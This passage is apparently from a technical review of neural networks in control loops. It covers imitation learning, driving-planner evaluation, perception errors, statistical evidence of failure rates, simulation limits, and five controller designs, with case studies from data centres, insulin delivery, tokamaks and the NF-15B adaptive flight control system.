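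Better data can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain imitation works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording can produce that spread. If an operator's valve moved slightly at random, the operator would have to keep correcting the temperature, so the recording would contain the recoveries that a network needs to learn. Unlike DAgger, this method never puts a partly trained network in control, but on a hazardous plant the noise must be small enough to be safe.

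Many robot developers use another technique, action chunking, in which the network computes several actions at once and the robot carries them all out before the network computes more. Reducing feedback in this way can help because a poor controller can amplify a deviation each time it reacts, while in a stable plant the deviation dies away if nothing reacts to it. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks keep deviations from growing exponentially if the plant is stable without feedback.

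*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tests whether this condition holds for simulated robot arms in twelve tasks, such as opening a drawer. Goyal changed one action slightly and measured whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. Most measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, deviations grew more often than they shrank, and letting the network replan at every step rarely turned clear growth into clear shrinkage. A developer who relies on the theorem would therefore have to establish stability for their own robot and task.

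### Driving planners on recordings and in simulation

Most measurements come from driving, because researchers can test the same planner in open loop and in closed loop. In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded scene and a program scores its plan, often by its distance from the path the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves a simulated car, and the next scene depends on where the car went.

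Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained a variety of steering networks in a simulated town. Error on recorded data was only weakly related to driving quality, and two networks with the same error could drive very differently. They explain, much as the scalar example would suggest, that uncorrelated errors make the car weave slightly, while a lasting bias to one side leads to a crash. The relationship between error and driving quality was stronger when they tested the networks on images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right, which resemble what a car would record after starting to turn the wrong way.

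*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, and found that open-loop and closed-loop scores ranked two of them in opposite orders. A simple network that received only the car's recent motion and the centreline of its route scored 86 out of 100 in open loop but 54 in closed loop. A rule for following the vehicle in front, more than twenty years old, scored 38 in open loop and 77 in closed loop.

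The open-loop test was partly unfair to the rule, which lost points whenever it chose a different lane from the human driver, however safely it drove. The closed-loop test may have been unfair to the network, since the simulated traffic followed the same rule, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that this could favour a planner of the same kind. Any such advantage cannot explain much of the difference, though, because the rule still scored 76 and the network 50 when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

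Newer open-loop tests predict closed-loop driving better than older ones. NAVSIM, now the main open-loop test, checks whether a four-second plan would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published open-loop results with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes. Distance from the human path had no significant correlation with the Bench2Drive score among seven planners. NAVSIM scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with it among the eight planners that had them.

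Eight planners is a small sample, and their order differed between the two tests. The planner with the best collision score came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive because, according to Wang and colleagues, it drove so cautiously that it lost points for slowness. A high rank correlation also helps only in choosing between planners. The planner that did best in closed loop scored 92 out of 100 on NAVSIM but completed only 70% of its Bench2Drive routes without an infraction.

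Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested four leading driving models on 269 turns at junctions, using three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives. The models had succeeded on 86–95% of the turns in NAVSIM under a strict rule, but in closed loop they passed only 9–68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100%. Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles in which the model was at fault. More often, the car left the road or hit something beside it.

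Gao and colleagues also measured the shift in inputs directly. When they placed one model at positions from the human recordings, its plan strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of the frames inside junctions. When the model drove by itself through the same junctions, the share rose to 12%. Only the positions it planned from had changed.

Gao and colleagues then intervened in individual turns to find out which errors mattered. Turning the car by 4° as it entered the junction made three models fail between 18% and 32% of the turns they had otherwise passed, but only when it was turned to one side, and that side differed between models. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. They also took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to compensate for the car's heading error, typically by less than 2°. With this correction, 36 of the turns succeeded, compared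 with three when the plans were rotated by the same amount in a random direction. The models were therefore often close to a successful turn, and failed because they did not correct a small heading error before it grew.

Training the network on states it had reached itself helped a great deal. Gao and colleagues retrained a small part of an open-source lane-keeping model, first on recordings and then with DAgger in a simulator. The model's pass rate in that simulator rose from 19% to 51% after the first stage and to 76% after the second. In two other simulators, which they had not used for training, the full process raised the pass rate from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%. Practising recoveries from artificial errors helped less. The model learned to correct more of those errors, but the turns it drove by itself did not improve.

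*Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the same open-source software, shows the risk of choosing between versions by their open-loop error. Among the versions compared, longer training on recordings produced the smallest distance from the human path but also the largest increase in runs that scored zero because the car was at fault.

### When an image recogniser feeds a controller

The stop-sign detector is a static recogniser, but once its output affects the brakes, it helps determine which images the camera records next. The loop can then fail because of the detector even if every other part is sound. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated a cruise control system that used two existing networks to estimate the distance to the vehicle in front and the car's position in its lane. The system violated its safety requirements in 45 scenarios, which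 covered various kinds of weather. They then replaced each estimate with the most dangerous state consistent with it, according to a statistical model of the networks' errors. This preserved safety in 33 of the 45 scenarios, and the car took on average only 2.8% longer to finish.

Persistent errors are especially dangerous. *EMPERROR* (2024) notes that a detector's errors often depend on the scene, such as an object's position relative to the car. One miss therefore tends to follow another, as with the branch in front of the stop sign. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. A tracking program keeps the vehicle in memory when the detector misses it, but drops it after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

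Suppose the detector misses the vehicle in 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing it in 14 given consecutive frames would be 0.05¹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. If instead a miss is followed by another miss 90% of the time, the chance becomes 0.05 × 0.9¹³, or about 1 in 80. The detector's average miss rate is 5% in both cases, so a test on shuffled images would give the same score. The planner also receives no warning, because, as *TRIM* (2026) points out, a missed object is a silent failure.

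Many isolated misses are harmless because the car detects the object in a later frame and can still brake in time. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises standard detection scores for treating all errors equally, and notes that a test without a planner cannot show which errors would trigger a safety-critical response. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a safety case for recognisers that considers only hazardous errors, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres. For the stopped vehicle, a suitable requirement would limit how often the detector misses it nine times in a row within a certain distance. Developers could still follow AMLAS to build the detector, but they would have to derive this requirement from the tracker, the brakes and the car's speed, and test the detector against it on continuous video.

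### Counting runs instead of inputs

The rule that *n* failure-free trials support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* still holds for a controller, but each trial has to be a complete run. The steps within a run depend on one another, so they do not count separately. If a run has 1,000 steps, 3,000 failure-free runs contain three million decisions, but they support only a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 runs. The starting states and disturbances in those runs also have to be representative of those in service.

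For a controller in continuous use, the natural unit is an hour of operation. To support a rate below 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, developers need

3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million failure-free hours.

One machine would take about 3,400 years. A fleet of 1,000 would take more than three years, and retraining the network during that time would restart the count.

Even 30 million test hours would be misleading if they included too few difficult situations. In one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, four models passed 87–91% of straight stretches of road but only 33–56% of turns of the same length. Test hours on motorways would therefore be weak evidence of how those models drive in a town.

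### How far simulation can replace real hours

Most of the hours could be run in simulation. If 1,000 copies of a simulator each ran 100 times faster than real time, 30 million hours would take 300 hours, or less than two weeks. That is realistic for a chemical vessel that a few equations can describe, but harder for a car that steers by camera, because the simulator has to produce a new image for every step. Wang and colleagues report that evaluating one driving model in the widely used simulator CARLA takes hours.

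Simulated hours also establish only the failure rate in the simulator, and feedback can amplify a small difference between the simulator and the real plant. Suppose the network in the scalar example outputs −0.22*x*. If the simulator uses the factor 1.2, the deviation shrinks by 2% at each step and every run ends safely. If the true factor is 1.25, the deviation grows by 3% at each step, and a deviation of 0.01 passes 0.1 after 78 steps. An error of about 4% in the factor reverses the result, and more runs in the same simulator would not reveal the error.

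Results differ by far more than 4% from one driving simulator to another. The table gives some of the pass rates that Gao and colleagues measured for turns.

| | HUGSIM | AlpaSim | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 68% | 9% | 33% |
| UniAD | 57% | 4% | 9% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 42% | 66% | 28% |
| garage | 51% | 54% | 41% |
| Replay of the human drive | 88% | 100% | 89% |

The simulators contain different turns, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the human drives show that most of the turns are possible in all three. Some models had a home simulator, in which their developers had trained them or reported results. These models passed an average of 64% of turns there and 36% elsewhere. A developer who tested only in the home simulator would have overestimated the model, and nobody knows which of the three simulators, if any, correctly predicts how a model performs on a real road.

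Other road users are another source of error. If simulated vehicles only repeat their recorded movements, they cannot brake for a car that behaves differently from the original driver. *Lao Siji* describes cars that stopped at the right time, moved off late and were then hit from behind by a recorded vehicle. HUGSIM has the opposite problem, because it adds scripted vehicles to most of its scenarios and steers some of them into the car. The recorded human drives score 0.88 without these vehicles and 0.15 with them, since a recording cannot swerve to avoid them.

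The scoring rules can matter as much as the simulation. Wang and colleagues cite a planner that scored 66 under one set of Bench2Drive rules and 74 under another. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the benchmark's comfort score depends mainly on details of the program and on how the program divides a drive into segments. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends that researchers support any claim about a planner with at least one test on real recordings and one in a simulator whose traffic reacts. Using both tests would expose some planners that do well on only one kind, but it would not provide a failure rate for real roads.

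Some developers replace the equations of a simulator with a network that has learned to predict the next camera image. Such a simulator has a feedback loop of its own, because each predicted image becomes an input to the next prediction. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) used such networks to forecast whether small racing cars would stay on the track. They warn that small errors accumulate until the predicted images no longer resemble the training data, and that a program trained to assess safety from real images then becomes unreliable or overconfident.

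*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop of researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, lists lack of relevance to real conditions as a weakness of testing and simulation. Developers can reduce this weakness by checking a simulator against reality one part at a time. For the vessel, they can measure how fast it heats at several valve settings and compare the results with the simulator's equations. They can also run the same controller on the real and simulated vessels and compare the temperatures. These checks are much weaker for a car, because no short list of measurements covers how pedestrians behave or how wet roads look at night. To confirm by counting failures alone that the real failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, developers would still need the 30 million hours of real operation that the simulator was supposed to replace.

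## Five ways to put a neural network in a control loop

How much a network's errors matter depends on the job engineers give it. In the chemical vessel, a network could set the steam valve, or it could only predict the temperature and leave the valve to conventional software. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three roles: a network can model the process, compute the control action or estimate a quantity that the controller needs. Networks that compute the action also differ in how they learn. They may imitate an existing controller, learn by trial and error before entering service, or keep learning in service. With the other two roles, that makes five designs, and engineers have tried all of them outside the laboratory.

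### The network predicts and an optimiser chooses

In the first design, the network replaces *g*, the physics of the vessel. It receives the current state and a proposed series of valve positions, and predicts the resulting temperatures. A conventional program, the optimiser, tries many proposals, discards those with a predicted temperature above the limit and picks the cheapest of the rest. It applies only the first valve position, takes a new reading and starts again. Control engineers call this method model predictive control and used it with ordinary equations long before they tried networks.

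This design is attractive for safety because the temperature limit stays in the software as an explicit rule. Engineers can also compare each prediction with the next reading, so they find out quickly if the network is getting worse. But the rule applies to the predicted temperature, and an optimiser tends to choose actions whose results the network predicts too favourably. Suppose that 100 proposed actions would all lead to the same temperature, and that the predictions are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the optimiser picks the action with the lowest predicted temperature, the actual temperature will be about 2.5 °C higher than predicted. Developers can allow for this with a wider margin, or keep the optimiser close to actions that appear often in the data.

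In 2018, Google let a system of this kind run the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the action predicted to use the least energy within safety limits. The local control system checked each instruction before carrying it out. Energy savings rose from 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months, as data accumulated. These savings show that the predictions were useful in ordinary operation, but they are weak evidence about rare failures. An overheated server hall is also less dangerous than a burst vessel.

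### The network imitates a trusted controller

Model predictive control takes a lot of computing because the optimiser has to compare many possible futures before each action. Developers can instead run the optimiser in advance on many situations, record its choices and train a network to reproduce them. The network receives the same readings as the original controller and outputs the action directly. The device then runs without the optimiser, but engineers can still compare the network's actions with the optimiser's.

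Researchers at the University of Virginia did this for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures the blood glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes and pumps insulin automatically. They used the network so that a more advanced algorithm could run on devices with little computing power, such as an insulin pump, according to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*. Earlier work at the same centre led to Control-IQ, a commercial system without the network, which US regulators have approved for people aged two and over, according to Medical Xpress' *Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency, study finds* (2024).

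Fifteen adults took part. MedPath's *Adaptive Motif-Based Control Neural Net Insulin Delivery*, a registry entry, describes a supervised hotel setting in which Control-IQ users switched to a research pump. Each participant used the network for 18 hours and the university's predictive controller in a separate session, in random order. Nobody was blinded, according to Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review, gives the results:

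| | Neural network | Predictive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time with glucose in the target range | 86.1% | 87.5% |
| Time with glucose below 70 mg/dL (too low) | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Computation | One-sixth | Full |

The difference in time in range is about 15 minutes in 18 hours. The trial is good evidence that imitation works under supervision, but very little evidence about safety. It covered 15 people for 18 hours each, or 270 hours in total. Even if nothing dangerous happened in that time, the 3/*n* rule would support only a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure in 90 hours, while SIL 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours.

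The safety argument for this design therefore relies mainly on how closely the network matches the original. The systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that a second imitation network, AIDANET, takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the version it replaced. When the developers compared the two on past data, 99% of the network's small insulin doses were within 0.0317 units of the original's, and there was no difference when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

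These figures come from recorded inputs, and small errors can compound once the network is in control. If a pump doses every five minutes, errors of 0.0317 units in the same direction add up to 0.38 units an hour, and many adults need only about one unit an hour between meals. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a closed-loop trial in which six adults used AIDANET at home for a week. With AIDANET, their mean glucose was 161 mg/dL, compared with 168 in a week of usual care, and they spent 1.6% of the time below 70. But in usual care they used their own commercial systems, so the trial did not isolate the effect of replacing the original controller with a network.

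### The network learns by trial and error and is then frozen

The third design uses reinforcement learning, so the network doesn't need a controller to imitate. For the vessel, the reward might be a point for every second near 80 °C, with a large penalty for exceeding the limit. Once the network performs well enough in simulation, the developers freeze its weights and connect it to the real plant. The network receives readings and a target, and outputs the action. The only conventional engineering left is the simulator and the equipment around the network.

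The best-known example is from 2022, when DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported tests on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnetic fields to keep a plasma, a gas hot enough to conduct electricity, away from its walls. Engineers usually control the plasma's position, current and shape with several separate controllers. In these tests, a conventional controller started the plasma and handed over to a single network at a set time. The network took in 92 measurements and set the voltages for 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It had trained only in simulation, yet it held the plasma in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

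The University of Würzburg ran a similar test in space on 30 October 2025. Its network, also trained in simulation, turned the small satellite InnoCube to a target orientation by changing the speed of spinning wheels on board. It did this during a nine-minute pass and succeeded again on later passes.

Both tests are impressive transfers from simulation to reality, but they provide little statistical evidence of reliability. A single success rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. Both teams could also tolerate a failure, because a lost plasma ends one experiment on a machine built for experiments, and a small research satellite has nobody on board.

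Freezing the network helps the safety argument because it becomes a fixed function that engineers can test and analyse. The reward is a separate problem. Because it is a sum, gains elsewhere can offset a breach that a safety requirement would forbid. Suppose a controller loses 1,000 points whenever it exceeds the limit. If it gains one extra point per run but exceeds the limit in one run out of 2,000, it still scores half a point more per run, on average, than a controller that forgoes the extra point and never exceeds the limit, so training will select for it. Raising the penalty increases the gain needed to offset a breach but doesn't rule out the trade-off, so developers still have to show separately that the trained network keeps within the limit.

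### The network estimates or tunes

The fourth design keeps a complete conventional controller. The network supplies something the controller needs, such as an estimate of the scale buildup in the vessel's heating coil, or adjusts the controller's settings. Fink and colleagues mention that engineers at CERN have used networks to estimate the parameters of radiation monitors. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, describes networks in control as typically improving a known conventional process and rarely replacing one.

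When a neural network adjusts a controller's settings, engineers need to limit how fast the settings change as well as how far. They can calculate which settings keep the loop stable and block any others, which makes this design look the easiest to defend, but frequent switching between stable settings can still make the loop unstable. Suppose a plant has two quantities, *a* and *b*, and its controller has two settings. At each step, the first setting turns (*a*, *b*) into (2*b*, 0), and the second turns it into (0, 2*a*). Either setting used alone brings both quantities to zero in two steps. But if the network alternates between them, starting with the first, (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), doubling the disturbance at every step.

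Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested an estimating network on people with diabetes in Oregon. Most artificial pancreas systems ask users to announce their meals. In this system, the network detected meals from the data and recommended a dose of insulin, while a predictive controller handled the remaining insulin delivery. The network detected 83.3% of meals, an average of 25.9 minutes after they began, and 16.6% of its detections were false. In the four hours after unannounced meals, the overall rise in glucose was not significantly different from the rise with a predictive controller alone.

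At those rates, someone who eats three meals a day would get about one false detection every two days. A false detection matters more here than in a system that only displays a warning, because nobody can take insulin back out of the body. Safety then depends on how large a dose the network may recommend, and on whether the conventional controller can make up for a wrong dose by withholding insulin later.

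### Learning in service before neural networks: the X-15

In the first four designs, the network's weights may no longer suit the plant if it changes in a way that the developers did not foresee. In the fifth design, the weights keep changing in service, in response to the difference between what the plant does and what it should do. An aircraft could then adjust to a jammed control surface within seconds, without any input identifying the fault.

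Control engineers had pursued this idea since the 1950s under the name adaptive control, using a few adjustable numbers instead of a network. Their most famous early test was the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew nearly 200 times from 1959 to 1968. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), describe the adaptive controller on one of the three aircraft. The controller raised its gains, which set how strongly it reacted to an error, until oscillations began at around half a cycle per second, and then lowered them. Pilots generally rated this aircraft as good as the other two or better, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

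The aircraft crashed on 15 November 1967, killing the pilot. An electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet degraded the controls. The aircraft drifted off its heading, reached 266,000 feet pointing 15° to the right, and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was left in an upside-down dive. The adaptive controller then began a sustained oscillation, which prevented any further recovery, and the aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet.

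Dydek and colleagues rebuilt the aircraft and the controller in simulation. When they cut one control surface's effect by 80%, the simulated aircraft drifted, spun and oscillated much like the real one. This fault is only a possible cause, since they had no recorded flight data and could not reproduce every event. They also replaced the old controller with a modern adaptive design, which completed the manoeuvre despite the same fault. One simulated failure is not enough to support their conclusion that all 200 flights would have been safe with the new design, but the comparison suggests that the weakness lay in the old controller's particular rule for changing the gains, which took no account of a sudden loss of control power.

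### How the F-15's weights changed in flight

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System brought neural networks into this line of work. The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 fighter with canards, small extra wings in front of the main ones. The first phase of the project used a network to identify the aircraft's aerodynamic properties. In the second phase, which began flying in early 2006, networks corrected the controls directly, without first diagnosing the fault.

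The conventional part of the system worked in three steps, which Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues set out in *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft* (2006):

1. A reference model converted the pilot's stick movement into the rotation that a well-behaved aircraft would make.
2. A standard feedback controller compared this with the actual rotation and worked out the acceleration needed to close the gap.
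3. A simplified model of the aircraft, run in reverse, gave the control surface positions that should produce that acceleration.

If a surface jams, the simplified model is wrong and the gap stays open. The networks then added a correction to the acceleration command. There was one network each for roll, pitch and yaw, with six, seven and ten inputs, and each was about as simple as a network can be. Its output was a weighted sum,

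*w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*b*ₙ,

where each *b* is an input, such as a command or a sensor reading. Eighty times a second, the program changed every weight by

Δ*w* = −*G*(*e b* + *L*|*e*|*w*) Δ*t*.

Here *e* measures the gap between desired and actual rotation, *G* sets the speed of learning, *L* sets the damping and Δ*t* is 0.0125 seconds. The first term changes a weight in the direction that should reduce the error, and changes it most when the weight's input and the error are both large. The minus sign is there because the system subtracts the network's output from the command. The second term pulls the weight back towards zero.

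With *e* = 2, *b* = 0.5, *G* = 0.4 and *L* = 0.5, a weight that starts at zero changes by −0.4 × 1 × 0.0125 = −0.005 in the first step. If the error stayed the same, the weight would reach about −0.33 after a second and would never go beyond −1, where the two terms cancel. In practice the correction should reduce the error, which slows learning.

The engineers also put a fixed limit on each weight and gave the learning "dead zones", which made the program ignore small errors so that the networks would not keep adjusting a healthy aircraft. They set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they observed during fairly aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failures. Separate safety monitors could disengage the experimental system.

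### What the proof of bounded error assumes

The method comes from Calise and Rysdyk, in *Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control using Neural Networks*, who proved that the tracking error and the weights stay within bounds. The core of the argument fits into a version with one error and one weight. Let *v* be the difference between the weight and its best possible value, and let the error change at the rate

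d*e*/d*t* = −*ke* + *vb* + *d*.

The first term is the conventional controller reducing the error, the second is the effect of the wrong weight, and *d* is whatever remains even with the best weight. Suppose that *d* is never larger than *D*, and that the update rule changes *v* at the rate −*γeb*, where *γ* is the speed of learning. Now define

*V* = *e*²/2 + *v*²/(2*γ*),

which is large if either the error or the weight is far from where it should be. Its rate of change is

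d*V*/d*t* = −*ke*² + *evb* + *ed* − *evb* = −*ke*² + *ed*.

The two terms that contain the wrong weight cancel, however wrong it is. So *V* falls whenever the error is larger than *D*/*k*, and the error cannot grow without limit. If *D* is zero, the error shrinks to zero. When the error is smaller than *D*/*k*, *V* may rise again because the weight can slowly drift, which is why the full rule includes the damping term.

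The cancellation depends on several assumptions:

- Some fixed set of weights would bring the network's correction to within *D* of what the aircraft needs, throughout a stated range of conditions.
- The aircraft starts well inside that range, and the pilot's commands stay within limits.
- The best weights stay the same during learning. A surface that jams once fits this assumption, while damage that keeps getting worse does not.
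- The control surfaces respond as the equation supposes, with no delay that it leaves out.

The last assumption fails to some extent on every real aircraft, and small violations can matter. Calise and Rysdyk simulated a simple aircraft whose control surfaces followed commands with an unmodelled lag. A lag with a time constant of 0.03 seconds made the basic learning rule unstable, while a modified rule stayed stable at 0.1 seconds. On the F-15, the delay between the networks and the flight computer was four to five computing steps, or 0.05 to 0.06 seconds. A pure delay in one aircraft is not directly comparable with a simulated lag in another, but the F-15's delay was clearly not negligible.

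Adaptive control had already been through a crisis over this assumption. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examined the algorithms of the time, whose stability proofs assumed that the designer's model had the right form. In its best-known example, the designer models the plant as a simple lag, written 2/(*s* + 1) in control engineers' notation. The real plant also has a much faster response, 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229), which a designer might reasonably ignore. Feedback of any strength is stable in the simple model, but the real plant becomes unstable when the feedback gain exceeds about 17.

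An adaptive controller can drive its own gain past that point even when nothing has broken. If the command oscillates at about 16 radians per second (2.6 cycles per second), the real plant moves in the opposite direction to its input, so the learning rule strengthens the feedback when it should weaken it. A small constant disturbance can have the same result more slowly, because it leaves a permanent error that keeps increasing the gain.

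*Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, still warns that unmodelled dynamics or certain disturbances can make such controllers unstable. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that keeping the adjustable numbers within suitable limits keeps the system bounded for a class of plants that includes Rohrs's example. The proof covers plants that the designer models with a single state, which is far simpler than an aircraft. Rohrs's result changed what engineers expect a stability proof to cover, and a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists guaranteed robustness margins among later advances. The timeline also describes adaptive control as widely used in industry.

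### What the F-15 flights found

The main test simulated a jam in the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. With the surface stuck, pulling the stick back raised the nose with only half the usual force and also rolled the aircraft. In simulation before the flights, the networks had reduced the vertical disturbance during a roll by about 40%, but the stick movements followed a script and did not react to the aircraft.

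Two test pilots then flew in close formation with another aircraft. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports the pilots' ratings on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. The table shows the ratings for precise position-keeping.

| Position of jammed surface | Pilot | Networks off | Networks on |
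|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Neutral | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A noticed in one of the tests that the aircraft was more responsive, and measurements confirmed it, with about 30% less unwanted roll. Pilot B twice experienced a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's response and each correction makes the next swing worse. This does not contradict the proof, because the oscillation is bounded. The proof also assumes that the pilot's commands do not depend on the aircraft's response, but a pilot who reacts to the aircraft closes a second loop around the first.

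Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to individual weights, which was possible because there were only 23. One weight in the pitch network had grown and distorted the response in roll. Changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.5 would have corrected the distortion. That weight hardly moved because, even while the aircraft was oscillating, the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, which was meant to prevent unnecessary learning.

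Pilot A's first two ratings improved from 5 to 3 with the networks off. The pilots were learning to fly the damaged aircraft, partly by moving the stick diagonally without realising it. Their learning makes the benefit of the networks harder to measure, and it also changed the data the networks learned from.

*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues, 2009) explains that one of the network's original inputs contained the feedback controller's own output, which was computed from the same error that drove the learning. That output and the error usually had the same sign, so the product *eb* kept pushing the weight in one direction. Delays left an error that the network could not remove, the weight grew, and the stronger reaction caused oscillations, which produced more error. Rohrs and colleagues had described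 something similar. The engineers then redesigned the system to remove this input, slow learning during violent manoeuvres, make the weights decay and use a single, smaller dead zone for each axis.

With the surface stuck in the neutral position, the average rating was 4 without networks, 5 with the first version and 3 with the redesigned version. The largest roll error in a standard manoeuvre fell from about 14 to 7 degrees per second. Burken and colleagues say that firm conclusions about the ratings would need more data. The engineers had also designed the redesigned version after studying this same failure.

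A second kind of test made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards moved. The first version of the networks did better here. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* (2008), measured how much the strength of the pitch feedback could fall before the aircraft became unstable. At the largest change flown with the networks, it could fall by about 18% with them off and 44% with them on. Bosworth adds in a separate summary that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning, and that only very aggressive stick movements made the safety monitors disengage the system.

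However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated one test manoeuvre without resetting them, and one reached its limit. The feedback kept getting stronger, which improved the match with the reference model but reduced the margin at high frequencies, where the aircraft's structure can start to vibrate. The learning rule had no measurement of that margin, so it would react only after oscillations had begun. To calculate the margins, Bosworth had to treat the weights as constant, at their average values during the manoeuvre.

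*Intelligent Control with Artificial Neural Networks for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (de Farias and Bessa, 2022) proposes the fifth design for medicine. Its network adapts to the patient while it controls insulin, needs no model of the patient and comes with a stability analysis. Experience with the F-15 suggests asking how the analysis treats the long delay before insulin acts, and whether its error bound is narrow enough to exclude dangerously low glucose.

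### Feedforward and recurrent networks

Engineers who have settled on one of the five designs still have to decide whether the network should have a memory. A feedforward network computes its output from its current inputs alone. A recurrent network also keeps an internal state *h*, which it updates at each step:

*h*(*t*+1) = *φ*(*h*(*t*), *x*(*t*)).

Memory is useful when one reading is not enough to determine the state of the plant. A vessel at 80 °C may be heating up or cooling down, and each case needs a different valve position. A feedforward network can handle this if it receives, say, the last ten readings together, but the developers must choose how many readings to include, and the network cannot use older ones. A recurrent network can learn what to retain from earlier readings.

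However, past errors can persist in a recurrent network's internal state. Suppose the state keeps 99% of its previous value and adds each new reading. One faulty reading still has 37% of its original effect after 100 steps. If the network instead used a window of the last ten readings, the faulty reading would have no direct effect after ten steps. A recurrent network may also give different outputs for the same reading, so each test case has to be a whole history of readings. Fink and colleagues restrict their review to feedforward networks because recurrent ones are much harder to verify.

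The TCV team controlled the plasma with a feedforward network to keep it fast, and used a recurrent network only during training, to help judge the feedforward network's actions. On the F-15, the first version of the yaw network took its own previous output as an input, but the redesigned version did not. Burken and colleagues warn that feeding a network's correction back into it can cause instability.

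A recurrent network can also adapt in service while its weights stay fixed, which makes the distinction between frozen and learning networks less clear. If developers train it on many different simulated plants, it can learn to infer from recent readings which kind of plant it is controlling and to act accordingly. Engineers can at least test this kind of adaptation before service, because the rule that governs it is fixed.

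### Where practitioners agree

| Design | What enters and leaves the network | Conventional engineering that remains | Main safety argument | Trial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the plant | State and proposed actions in, future states out | Optimiser with explicit limits | Limits are written down, and each prediction can be compared with the next reading | About 30% energy saving in Google's data centres |
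| Imitate a controller | Readings in, action out | Original controller, as a benchmark | Closeness to a trusted controller | Glucose in range 86.1% of the time, against 87.5% |
| Learn by reward, then freeze | Readings and target in, action out | Surrounding equipment and simulator | Tests and analysis of a fixed function | Successful transfer from simulation on TCV and InnoCube |
| Estimate or tune | Signals in, estimate or setting out | Complete controller | Limits on what the network can change | 83.3% of meals found, after 26 minutes on average |
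| Learn in service | Commands, sensor readings and errors in, correction out | Complete controller and safety monitors | Proof of bounded error, under assumptions | F-15 rating 4 without networks, 5 with the first version, 3 after redesign |

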